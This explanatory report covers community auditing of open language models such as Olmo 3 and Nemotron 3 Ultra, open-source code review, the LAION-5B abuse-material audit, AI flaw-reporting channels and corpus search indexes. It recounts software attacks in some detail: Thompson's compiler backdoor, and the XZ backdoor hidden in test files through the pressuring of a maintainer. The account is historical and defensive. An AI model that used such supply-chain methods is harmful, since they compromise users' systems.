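# Auditing AI systems through open training data and open alignment processes

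## What must a developer publish before outsiders can audit a model?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An audit is a check of such a model, or of a claim about it, by someone outside the team that built it. Most auditors have only the finished model, so they ask it questions and grade the answers. A few developers also publish the text the model learned from, the code that trained it, copies saved along the way, and the examples and reward rules that turned it into an assistant. Anyone can then download this material and look for problems without asking the developer's permission, which is called community auditing. The idea comes from open-source software, where people read code written by others and report bugs.

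The best-known of these developers is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. Ai2 says that independent researchers working with its releases have found unintended model behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge, among other things. Its Olmo 3 model family, from November 2025, is among the most complete releases so far. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the models were made in enough detail to trace the process from the original web pages to the rewards used at the end of training.

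### How a language model is made

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It reads text in tokens, units a little shorter on average than an English word, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of T tokens x₁ … x_T, training lowers the loss

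L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gave high probability to what the text actually contained.

A developer has to publish both the text it collected and the text the model read, because the two can differ substantially. The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion web documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 9.7 billion after filtering out junk and duplicates. They added academic PDFs, program code from GitHub and some smaller sources. The resulting pool held about 9.3 trillion tokens, and the model never read a good part of it. The team sorted the web text by topic and estimated quality, dropped weak pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Web text shrank from 8.14 trillion tokens in the pool to 4.51 trillion in the training mix, while code grew from 137 billion to 409 billion. An auditor who saw only the pool would underestimate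 the model's exposure to code by a factor of three.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, a single pass through roughly this mix. It produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and logs of the loss over time. Mid-training comes next and uses a much smaller selection with a high share of mathematics, code, questions with answers, and worked reasoning. The Olmo team then ran a short extra stage on long documents so that the model could handle inputs of about 65,000 tokens.

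The later stages matter even though they use a small share of the tokens. On the team's combined maths score, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 rose from 23.5 after pretraining to 59.8 after mid-training, then fell to 54.4 after training on long documents. Someone with only the final weights can measure the 54.4 but can't tell that mid-training, with under 2 percent of the tokens, produced most of it.

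At this point the model does little more than continue text. Post-training makes it an assistant, usually in several steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same prediction loss to example conversations that show the desired answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length, the better answer in each pair came from Qwen 3 32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the worse one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. The stronger model's answer was marked as better without any person comparing the two, which an outsider would be unlikely to guess from the word "preference".

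The last step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, a program scores each, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If rᵢ is the score of answer i, the size and direction of the push is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

so a group in which every answer scores the same teaches nothing, and the Olmo team discards it. For a maths problem the program compares the result with a reference answer. For code it runs tests. General chat has no such test, and there another language model reads the answer and gives it a mark between 0 and 1. What this stage leaves behind is a set of prompts, the scoring programs and the instructions to the judge. Anyone who wants to know what the developer rewarded needs all of them.

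### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and outsiders can use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download the final weights of an open-weight model, such as Qwen, Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, but its training data stays private. An auditor can run such a model offline, retrain it, and examine its internal values as it runs. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code, recipes and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's release announcement, *Olmo 3*, lists only training data, code and weights, and legal definitions of openness differ from both.

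Releases can fall between these levels. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on Ai2's first model, reports that Mixtral 8x7B came with weights and a brief report, while LLaMA came with detailed instructions for adapting it. The individual items released matter more to an auditor than the label, because each item lets the auditor investigate a different question.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can then ask | In the Olmo 3 release |
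|---|---|---|
| Final weights | How does the model behave, also after retraining, and what happens inside it? | Base, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero models |
| Training corpus | Does it contain a given text, private record or test question? | Dolma 3, both the pools and the training mixes |
| Data-processing code | What did the developer throw out, and what did it repeat? | Tools for filtering, deduplication and mixing |
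| Training code | Does the described procedure yield a model like this one? | OLMo-core and Open Instruct |
| Training logs | Did the run go as described? | Logs for all four model lines |
| Intermediate checkpoints | At which stage did a behaviour appear? | Checkpoints from every stage |
| Post-training data and reward rules | Which answers did the developer teach the assistant to prefer? | Dolci datasets, with the code for the rewards |
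| Evaluation code | Do the published scores come out again? | OLMES, plus a tool that removes test questions from training data |

Scores are hard to interpret without the evaluation code. Ettinger and colleagues limited every model they compared to 32,000 tokens, and they note that the developers of one competitor, K2-V2, use 128,000. They also repeated their tests and found that scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a one-point lead on that test could be due to chance.

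Weights alone aren't enough for an audit, although an auditor can do a lot with them. In reinforcement learning experiments on open-weight models, researchers found that spurious rewards could improve test scores as much as true ones. Ettinger and colleagues point to contamination as a cause. If the mid-training data already contained the test questions, almost any further training might bring out memorized answers. But the developers had kept that data private, so nobody outside could check. The Olmo 3 team built the RL-Zero line for this reason. It applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with prompts that the team screened against its own pretraining and mid-training data.

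### What Olmo 3 contains

Olmo 3 Base comes in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the other lines start from it. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. On 12 December 2025 Ai2 added Olmo 3.1, which includes the first 32-billion Instruct model and a stronger 32-billion Think model. The latter came from another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of training. The datasets behind Base and Think are these:

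| Dataset | Stage | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 Mix | Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens, from a pool of 9.31 trillion |
| Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, from a pool of 2.19 trillion |
| Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | Long documents | 50 billion tokens (7B) or 100 billion (32B), from a pool of 639 billion |
| Dolci Think SFT | SFT | About 2.27 million examples (7B) or 2.25 million (32B) |
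| Dolci Think DPO | DPO | 200,000 pairs |
| Dolci Think RL | Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts |

Web pages make up 76 percent of the pretraining mix, academic PDFs 14 percent and code 7 percent. Most of the rest is mathematics, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04 percent. Few people can handle six trillion tokens, so Ai2 also published samples of 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for mid-training. Repeating the whole process would take about as much computing as Ai2 used, which was 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or $2.75 million at two dollars per GPU-hour, not counting the extra training for Olmo 3.1.

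Outsiders who have both the data and the checkpoints can come up with their own questions. For example, Olmo 3 Think 32B got 68.8 on the team's combined safety score and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B got 83.6, but the only training between them was more reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Those prompts cover maths, code, exact instructions and general chat, with no category for safety, so an outsider might ask what raised the score. One place to look is the chat prompts, because some come from Tülu 3, an older Ai2 dataset from which the team also took safety prompts for SFT. Longer reasoning training might also help with safety tests in general, or the tests might reward something else. An outsider with only the two sets of weights would have the scores but no obvious way to investigate the difference.

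The training mixes in this release are reconstructions of the data that the team sampled during the runs. This should matter little to someone searching for a text, but it could matter to someone trying to repeat the training exactly. For the 32-billion-parameter base model, the team did the mid-training twice with different random seeds, averaged the two sets of weights, and later averaged the last three checkpoints of the long-document stage. A behaviour in the final model might therefore be weak or missing in the models that were averaged.

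The bigger gap, to my eye an underrated one in most talk of "full traceability", concerns where the newer data came from.

Other companies' models generated much of the mid-training and post-training text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced reasoning examples for mid-training, and QwQ-32B (from the Qwen family) and DeepSeek R1 produced most of the SFT answers. An auditor can read every one of these examples but can't find out what shaped the models that generated them. Two teams have filtered out political content from such examples, but they could catch only what their filters recognised. Ettinger and colleagues removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, and NVIDIA (2026), documenting a model discussed below, reports removing teacher-model examples that promoted nationalistic narratives.

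### Other fully open releases

Olmo 3 has a handful of relatives, most of them from universities, non-profits and public projects.

- Pythia (2023) is a suite of models with a shared recipe and public checkpoints, and researchers have used it widely to study memorisation. It shows its age: according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest Pythia scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.
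- OLMo 2 is Ai2's previous generation. Its 32-billion-parameter model read 6.5 trillion tokens in pretraining.
- Apertus, from the Swiss AI initiative, has 8 or 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training.
- Marin, from Stanford, comes in 8 and 32 billion parameters.
- SmolLM3, from the company Hugging Face, has 3 billion parameters and read 11.2 trillion tokens, a lot for its size.
- K2-V2, from the LLM360 project, has 70 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues call Olmo 3 the strongest fully open family of base models, yet in their own comparison an updated K2-V2 beats the 32-billion Olmo 3 on maths, 72.9 to 61.9.
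- Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, has five sizes from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on a single machine with eight GPUs, so a university group could afford to train it again with something changed.

### How far Nvidia goes

NVIDIA publishes far more than most companies that build large models. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it promised to release weights, software, recipes and "all data for which we hold redistribution rights". That last condition matters because it excludes any training data NVIDIA has no right to redistribute. The largest model in the family, Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026), has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. NVIDIA released its base and finished weights, several new datasets, and the reward model that scored answers during training.

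NVIDIA writes that "major portions" of the pretraining and fine-tuning corpora are public. Anyone can download a sample, but the remaining code, maths and multilingual data requires approval, so outsiders can't audit all of it without permission. NVIDIA also lists private datasets, some its own and some belonging to others. The gaps in the process are larger. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe*, the long-document data is not open, and neither are the intermediate checkpoints and specialised teacher models behind the final post-training stages, so outsiders can't reconstruct those stages from start to finish.

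If a developer releases only part of its training corpus, an auditor who finds no trace of a test question in the public part can't rule out that it is in the private part. For example, Nvidia lists a private dataset named "Scale HLE". HLE is the usual abbreviation of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, and Nvidia reports that Ultra scores 26.7 on it. The dataset may be harmless practice material. Nvidia deserves credit for listing it, but outsiders can't check what it contains.

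Ultra therefore falls between open-weight and fully open. The series is still growing. In October, Briski (2026) introduced two Nemotron 3.5 models in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, and Hintze reports in *KI-Agenten auf Speed* that Nemotron 4 is due in early 2027.

### How far behind the fully open models are

Auditors often study a fully open model to learn about models that aren't fully open, so it matters how close the two are in capability. Olmo does well against open-weight models of similar size and generation. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B beats Qwen 3 32B by 78.1 to 70.9 on the 2025 questions of AIME, a mathematics competition, but loses by about 57 to 67 on GPQA and by 83 to 90 on a test of programming problems.

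But that comparison covers only mid-sized models from 2025. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, written around Ultra's release, names the Chinese models Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 as the most capable open-weight models for building agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Nvidia puts Ultra roughly level with the leading open models, and Ultra scores 87 on GPQA. The test settings differ from Ai2's, but hardly enough to explain a thirty-point gap. Closed models are further ahead. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* already placed Olmo 3 behind the top frontier models, and those have improved a lot by December 2026. Ai2's newest suite, Olmicro, is meant for research, not for closing that gap.

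Pretraining effort doesn't account for all of this. Measured roughly as active parameters times tokens, it is nearly equal for K2-V2 (70 billion times 15 trillion) and Ultra (55 billion times 20 trillion). K2-V2 gets 64 on GPQA in Ai2's tests. Ultra has about eight times as many total parameters and much more elaborate post-training, which is the part of Ultra that outsiders can't reconstruct.

How much the gap matters depends on what an auditor wants to learn. A result about how models memorise repeated text has a decent chance of holding for larger models. Agents are harder to study with a weaker model. Ultra resolves 71.9 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, which involve repairing real faults in existing software, while Ai2 tested Olmo 3's finished models mostly on maths problems, logic puzzles, short programs, exam questions and chat. If a bad habit appears only when a model works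 alone for hours on a large task, Olmo 3 may be too weak to show it, however completely Ai2 has documented its training.

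## How does reviewing training data compare with reviewing source code?

Publishing the material, as Ai2 does, is only the first step in open-source review. Programmers put a project's source code, the text they write, on a public site. Other people read the code or use the program and report faults to the maintainers, who run the project. A maintainer writes a patch, a small change to the source. Someone then rebuilds the program with a compiler, which translates the source into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Most users download the binary instead of compiling it themselves, so they also need a way to check that it came from the published source.

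The usual argument for trusting this cycle comes from Eric Raymond, a programmer who studied how volunteers built the Linux operating system in the 1990s. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," he wrote in *Release Early, Release Often*, and he named the claim Linus's Law after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds. More fully, he claimed that if a project has enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Raymond reasoned that people can hunt for bugs in parallel without much coordination. They have different tools and habits and use the program in slightly different ways, so a bug that defeats one person may be easy for another. Torvalds corrected him on one point, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

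### Why reading the source isn't enough

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a fault that no reader of source code could find. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, changed a compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. But a compiler is itself a program, and people use the old version to compile the new one. So Thompson added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new version. After compiling this once, he could delete both changes from the source, and every compiler built with the resulting binary would still contain them and add his password to the login program. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would help.

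Programmers' main defense against this kind of attack is the reproducible build. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, define it as a build that produces a bit-for-bit identical file on any machine from the same source and tools. Several independent people can then compile the program and publish a checksum, a short string computed from the resulting file. Users compute the checksum of the binary they downloaded and reject the file if it doesn't match the published checksum. If an attacker breaks into one company's build server and alters the program, the other builders' checksums won't match the altered file. If users trust the checksum that most builders publish, the attacker would have to take over at least half of the builders.

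Most software doesn't build reproducibly without some work. Compilers write the date or a folder name into the binary, and parallel jobs finish in a different order each time. Debian, a large Linux distribution, looks for such problems by building each package twice under conditions that differ in more than 30 ways, with the second machine's clock set 18 months ahead. By 2021, after seven years of effort, over 95 percent of its more than 30,000 packages could pass this test. Debian made reproducibility a requirement in May 2026. Its software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible, according to *bits from the release team* (2026).

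This doesn't fully answer Thompson. If all the builders use the same infected compiler, they will get the same infected binary and their checksums will match. A matching checksum also doesn't show whether the source is any good.

### Heartbleed and XZ

The Heartbleed bug, disclosed in 2014, is evidence against Raymond's claim. OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts connections for a large share of the web, and a version with the bug had been in circulation since March 2012. The bug was in a small feature that lets one computer check that another is still there. The first computer sends some data along with its length, and the second sends the data back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed*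 (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) estimates that between 24 and 55 percent of encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first.

The faulty OpenSSL code had been public for almost 27 months when Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the fault on 21 March 2014 while going through that part of the code line by line. Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug* recounts that engineers at Codenomicon, a security company, found it independently on 2 April while updating features for their employer. OpenSSL published the fault and the fix on 7 April.

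Many people could have reviewed the OpenSSL code earlier. Schneier (2014) writes in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that a graduate student made the mistake as an unpaid volunteer, that a consultant approved it, and that none of the thousands of large companies using OpenSSL reviewed the code after its release. The student, Robin Seggelmann, told reporters that the project had many users but very few active participants. The Register (2014) counted 429,699 lines of code and asked who would want to audit that.

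The XZ Utils case of 2024 was a deliberate attack. XZ is a set of compression tools, and on several Linux systems the program that handles remote logins loads part of it. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows an attacker who used the name Jia Tan and whose first patch, sent in October 2021, was harmless. Lasse Collin, the maintainer, ran XZ as an unpaid hobby and had said his resources were too limited. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed him to hand over control. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly, and bug reports went to both Tan and Collin.

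On 23 February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data, and the next day he published a new version. The backdoor let the attacker run commands on a machine without logging in. The script that activated it was in the release archive, which distributions download and compile, but not in the public source repository, which a reviewer would normally read. Release archives often contain extra files, so this didn't look strange.

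Andres Freund noticed instead that logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time. In his public warning of 29 March, Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds where it used to take 0.3. He adds that he is not a security researcher. The backdoor had been public for 34 days and had mostly reached pre-release systems. A reproducible build would not have exposed it, since every honest rebuild of the same archive would have contained the same backdoor. (One of Tan's early patches fixed an apparent reproducible-build problem.)

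Raymond counted users as well as people who read the code, but users can only notice a fault that affects them. The XZ backdoor slowed something down, which a curious user noticed, and the public source let him trace the cause. Heartbleed caused no trouble in normal use, so OpenSSL's millions of users didn't notice it, and it lasted until security specialists found it. Two teams did so within two weeks of each other, which may be a coincidence but fits Schneier's view that the mistake should have been obvious. OpenSSL needed a few people to read the code carefully, and it made no difference that many more could have read it. Both cases are famous failures, and faults that reviewers catch early don't become famous, so we can't tell from these two how often review works.

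### Five conditions for review

When code review does work, it depends on at least five conditions, and each is harder to meet for a trained model.

1. Reviewers can read the material. Mehta could go through the part of OpenSSL that interested him by himself. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is far too long for that, so people have to rely on searches and samples.
2. Reviewers can work out what a line does. From the missing length check in OpenSSL, a programmer can deduce exactly what an attacker would receive. A training document shifts billions of weights by tiny amounts, and its effect depends on everything else the model reads.
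3. Outsiders can check the build. A Debian volunteer can recompile a package and compare checksums. Repeating a large training run costs millions of dollars, and different hardware may give slightly different weights.
4. A fix is cheap. OpenSSL needed one more check and a recompile. Deleting a document from a corpus leaves the finished weights as they were, and the developer has to retrain the model or find some way to adjust it.
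5. People have a reason to look. Companies that run OpenSSL have their own secrets to protect, and some pay rewards for bugs. The most capable and widely used models are closed, so fewer people have a stake in what a public corpus contains.

Even when a fix is easy, operators still have to install it. Durumeric and colleagues found that the 500 most popular sites had all patched Heartbleed within 48 hours, but 3 percent of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. When the team wrote to operators of vulnerable machines, patching went up by 47 percent, so a good part of the delay was because nobody had told them.

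### The audit of LAION-5B

One audit of an image dataset has gone through nearly the whole cycle, and the steps are the same as for text. LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption. The non-profit LAION compiled it from Common Crawl and published it in 2022, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION later pointed out that the dataset contains no images and that the organisation had run filters for illegal content before releasing it.

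In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for child sexual abuse material that the filters had missed. He reported 1,008 live links to confirmed or likely material. That is about one link in six million, too rare to find by sampling. Thiel also couldn't open suspicious links to check them, because possessing such an image is a crime in many countries.

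Hashes avoid this problem. A hash is a short string computed from a file, always the same for the same file, that nobody can turn back into the picture. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images. An auditor compares those lists with the hashes of the images in the dataset, and a match identifies a picture without anyone having to see it. The Stanford audit relied on information from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. LAION later used the same method with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with Thiel's own list. LAION didn't have to visit any links, because it had computed hashes for the whole dataset in early 2023 to detect anyone swapping the pictures behind them.

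LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023. In its account of the repair, LAION (2024) complains that it heard of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is fair by the standards of software security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the maintainer first so that a fix is ready when the news comes out. They don't always follow this practice strictly, however. Google patched its own servers against Heartbleed eleven days before it told OpenSSL.

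LAION took eight months to repair the dataset and published Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs, on 30 August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links that matched the hash lists, including Thiel's 1,008, and guessed that most of the others were dead. The two organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the links would have stayed in without Thiel's list. LAION also removed 65 million further entries that had suspicious words in their captions and that an automatic classifier had scored as almost certainly unsafe. A stricter version leaves out 176 million. Both versions are available only to people who state their affiliation and agree to conditions, so the cleaned dataset is slightly less open than the old one.

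LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to potential abuse material, and says this refutes claims of many thousands. But the upper bound holds only for material that the child-protection organisations already knew about, and the true number could well be higher. The hashes LAION used change completely if someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so the check would miss altered copies as well as images that nobody had yet reported.

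Old copies were a harder problem, because LAION could ask people to delete them but couldn't force them to. It also couldn't publish a list of the bad links, because that would have been a directory of abuse material. Instead, anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new release and delete every entry missing from the new one. The missing entries include tens of millions of harmless links along with the few illegal ones, so the comparison doesn't reveal which are illegal.

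Cleaning the dataset doesn't change what models have already learned from the old version. The Stanford report recommended that developers retire those models and stop distributing them "where feasible". According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, around the time the cleaned dataset came out. The removal prevents new downloads from that page, but existing copies of the weights still work.

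Thiel thought that a scrape of the entire web should have stayed within research, if anyone made one at all, and that an open release needed far more rigorous checks. LAION answers that he could inspect the data only because it was open. Both seem right. A company that trains privately on the same web pages might have the same material in its data, and no outsider could run Thiel's check on it.

### Where to report a fault

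Someone who finds a software flaw normally reports it privately to the maintainer, and a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can alert everyone else affected. Researchers have spent some years trying to build a similar system for AI. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues proposed one in 2025 in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), they wanted a standard report form and legal protection for people who test models in good faith, since many companies' terms discourage outside testing. They also wanted a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports between companies and track repairs. Co-author Ruth Appel argued that telling one developer isn't enough, because a flaw in one system often exists in others trained on similar data.

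Existing channels for reporting AI flaws vary widely. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared twelve of them in *FLARE-AI* (2026) and found that the forms have between 7 and 53 fields, only three allow anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations. They found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors. Researchers who found a flaw affecting several companies often had to fill in several forms that asked for much the same information.

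In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe their flaw-reporting system, FLARE-AI. It requires six answers and produces a single report that software can sort and forward. The reporter chooses who receives it. They launched the system as a demonstration in July 2026, and only a few organisations had then agreed to receive reports through it.

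These reporting channels don't suit faulty datasets very well. Four of the twelve belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and accept reports only about those companies' systems. The other eight take reports about any AI system, so someone could probably report a dataset fault there, but the report might not reach the people who had trained on the data. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through shared training data. Their system would not have carried Thiel's report either. Reporters state at the start whether a case involves child sexual abuse material, and if it does, the system directs them to the authorities. This is sensible given the law, but it leaves the dataset's users uninformed.

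FLARE-AI uses the model named in a report to decide who receives it. To do the same for a report about a dataset, it would need a list of every model trained on that dataset, which outsiders can't compile while developers keep their training data private. Google has confirmed that it used LAION data for the first version of its image generator Imagen, according to PetaPixel, but nobody has a full list of the models trained on LAION-5B.

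## What can be found by searching the training data?

Nobody can read all of a modern model's training data. The training text for OLMo 2 32B is about 4.6 trillion tokens, not counting repeats. At 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 115,000 working years of 2,000 hours to read it. A language model could read it for about $460,000, assuming a price of 10 cents per million tokens. At ten times that price, reading it would cost more than Ai2 paid to train Olmo 3. So auditors mostly study how the developer filtered the text, and then search the remaining text for particular things.

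### How Ai2 built Dolma

Ai2 assembled Dolma, the English corpus for its first OLMo model, by cutting about 200 terabytes of raw text down to 11. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports the thresholds used and, for most steps, the share of text removed.

| Source | Kind of text | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 3.73 billion | 2,479 billion |
| GitHub | Code | 210 million | 411 billion |
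| Reddit | Posts and comments | 377 million | 89 billion |
| Semantic Scholar | Academic papers | 38.8 million | 70 billion |
| Project Gutenberg | Out-of-copyright books | 56,000 | 6 billion |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Encyclopedia articles and textbooks | 6.2 million | 4.3 billion |
| Total | | 4.37 billion | 3,059 billion |

The web pages went through these steps:

1. A small classifier estimated how likely each page was to be in English, and the team kept pages that scored at least 0.5. The rest made up 61.7 percent of the data by size.
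2. The same software deleted paragraphs that recur on many pages, mostly menus and headers. About 70 percent of paragraphs went. Together, the first two steps cut 175 terabytes to 28.
3. The team dropped pages whose web address it already had (53 percent of documents), then pages with identical text (15 percent of the remainder).
4. Simple rules removed text that doesn't look like prose. For example, a page needs between 50 and 100,000 words, and at least two of eight common words such as "the" and "with".
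5. Two classifiers, trained on labelled forum comments, scored each sentence for hate and obscenity. The team deleted sentences that scored above 0.4.
6. Search patterns picked out email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify computers on the internet. The team masked them on pages with five or fewer and dropped pages with more.
7. A last pass removed repeated paragraphs, about 19 percent of them.

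The toxicity step is probably the easiest to dispute. The team also tried a threshold of 0.0004, which removed 29 to 35 percent of the text instead of 5.5 to 7.3 percent, and models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on tests. But the team chose the lenient threshold because the filters overlapped so little that the strict one would have left too few tokens. Anyone who disagrees can rerun the step with the team's public software. The team estimates that filtering all 200 terabytes takes five days on one large rented machine. Training models to compare the results costs more, and the team's own test models had only 1.2 billion parameters, so there is little evidence for either threshold in larger models.

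Soldaini and colleagues also checked whether their classifiers treat some kinds of English unfairly. The language filter kept every document in a collection of spoken and written English from nine countries. For toxicity, they compared Reddit forums about particular places and found that the share of flagged comments differed by less than 5 percent between any two. The toxicity check assumes that people in all these forums are about equally toxic, which an outsider might well doubt.

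The paper is inconsistent in a few places. The main text says 0.02 percent of documents had personal data masked and 0.001 percent were dropped, while the datasheet in the appendix (a standard questionnaire about the dataset) gives 0.05 and 0.11 percent, though the two may be counting different things. The datasheet also swaps the patterns for phone numbers and IP addresses. These slips are small, but readers can only tell which version the team ran by checking the code and the corpus.

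It is harder to check what the team threw away. Ai2 doesn't offer the raw data for download, but researchers can ask for it. Common Crawl is still public, so an outsider could redo the web filtering and look at the rejected pages. The Reddit archive is now available only in unofficial copies. Rejected pages matter because someone had to decide what counts as good text. Soldaini and colleagues dislike the usual term "quality filter" and write that the criteria behind such filters are "inherently ideological".

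### What changed in Dolma 3

Ai2 replaced much of this pipeline for Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 snapshots of Common Crawl instead of 25 and raised the threshold for English to 0.65. They left Reddit and the Gutenberg books out of the pretraining mix and replaced the old collection of papers with academic PDFs they crawled themselves. The mid-training data did include Reddit posts and comments, which GPT-4o mini rewrote as multiple-choice questions.

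The new pipeline also removes near-copies. The team first removed exact copies, which made up 67 percent of the web documents that had passed the first filters. It then looked for pages that differ only in details such as a header, kept the most recently crawled page from each group, and dropped the rest, another 23 percent. This is sensible for training, but an auditor looking for an article's earlier wording may find only the later version. The team then cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which made up 14 percent of the remaining text.

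The biggest change is arguably in what counts as quality. The team used rules to filter Dolma and avoided trained quality classifiers, but it trained one for Dolma 3. The examples of good text came from chatbot conversations, instruction data and a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and the examples of bad text came from ordinary web pages. So a page scores well partly because it resembles the answers of a helpful assistant. In one illustration of the method, the team discards the lowest-scoring 40 percent of a topic and repeats the top 5 percent seven times. Outsiders can dispute this more easily than most filtering decisions because Ai2 published both the classifier and the pool of documents it was applied to. However, the pool doesn't contain the 214 billion web documents that earlier filters had rejected.

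Ettinger and colleagues spent about $11,300 running those earlier filters and the classifiers over 252.6 billion documents, or less than five cents per million documents. A university group could probably afford to label a whole corpus with its own small classifier.

### How exact search works

An auditor can answer many questions about training data by counting and searching. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a tool that uses these two operations to perform sixteen analyses, and ran it over more than 35 terabytes of text on a standard machine. They found that about half the documents were duplicates in both RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model, and LAION-2B-en, a set of English image captions related to LAION-5B. They also found personal data, toxic language, machine-generated text and test questions. The Dolma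 team ran the tool on its own corpus and found that Google Patents contributed more tokens than any other website.

Searching terabytes from beginning to end for each query would be far too slow, so search tools build an index first. Infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, uses a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some point to the end, and a suffix array lists the starting points of all suffixes in alphabetical order. For the text "to be or not to be", with one suffix per word and an end mark that sorts first, it looks like this:

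| Row | Starts at word | Text from there on | Word before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | (end) | be |
| 1 | 6 | be | to |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be | to |
| 3 | 4 | not to be | or |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be | be |
| 5 | 5 | to be | not |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be | (start) |

The second column is the suffix array. The entries that begin with "to be" are next to each other, in rows 5 and 6, so the phrase occurs twice, at words 5 and 1. To find the first and last matching rows, the program checks the middle of the list, keeps the half that contains the row it is looking for, and repeats. Even with a trillion rows, this takes about 40 steps for each of the two rows.

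The problem is storage. Infini-gram's index is about six times as large as the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, got this down to 0.44 times with an FM-index, a structure that biologists use to search DNA. It keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, plus a compressed version of the last column above. That column is enough to search a phrase backwards. Suppose the program has found the rows that begin with "be", from row a = 1 up to but not including row b = 3. To put a word w in front, it computes

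a′ = C(w) + R(w, a)
b′ = C(w) + R(w, b)

where C(w) is the number of entries in the text, including the end mark, that sort before w, and R(w, i) is how often w appears in the last column above row i. For "to", C is 5, R(to, 1) is 0 and R(to, 3) is 2. The new range runs from row 5 up to but not including row 7, which gives the same two matches. The real index does this with bytes instead of words. It doesn't need a separate copy of the text, because it can rebuild any passage by walking backwards through the same column.

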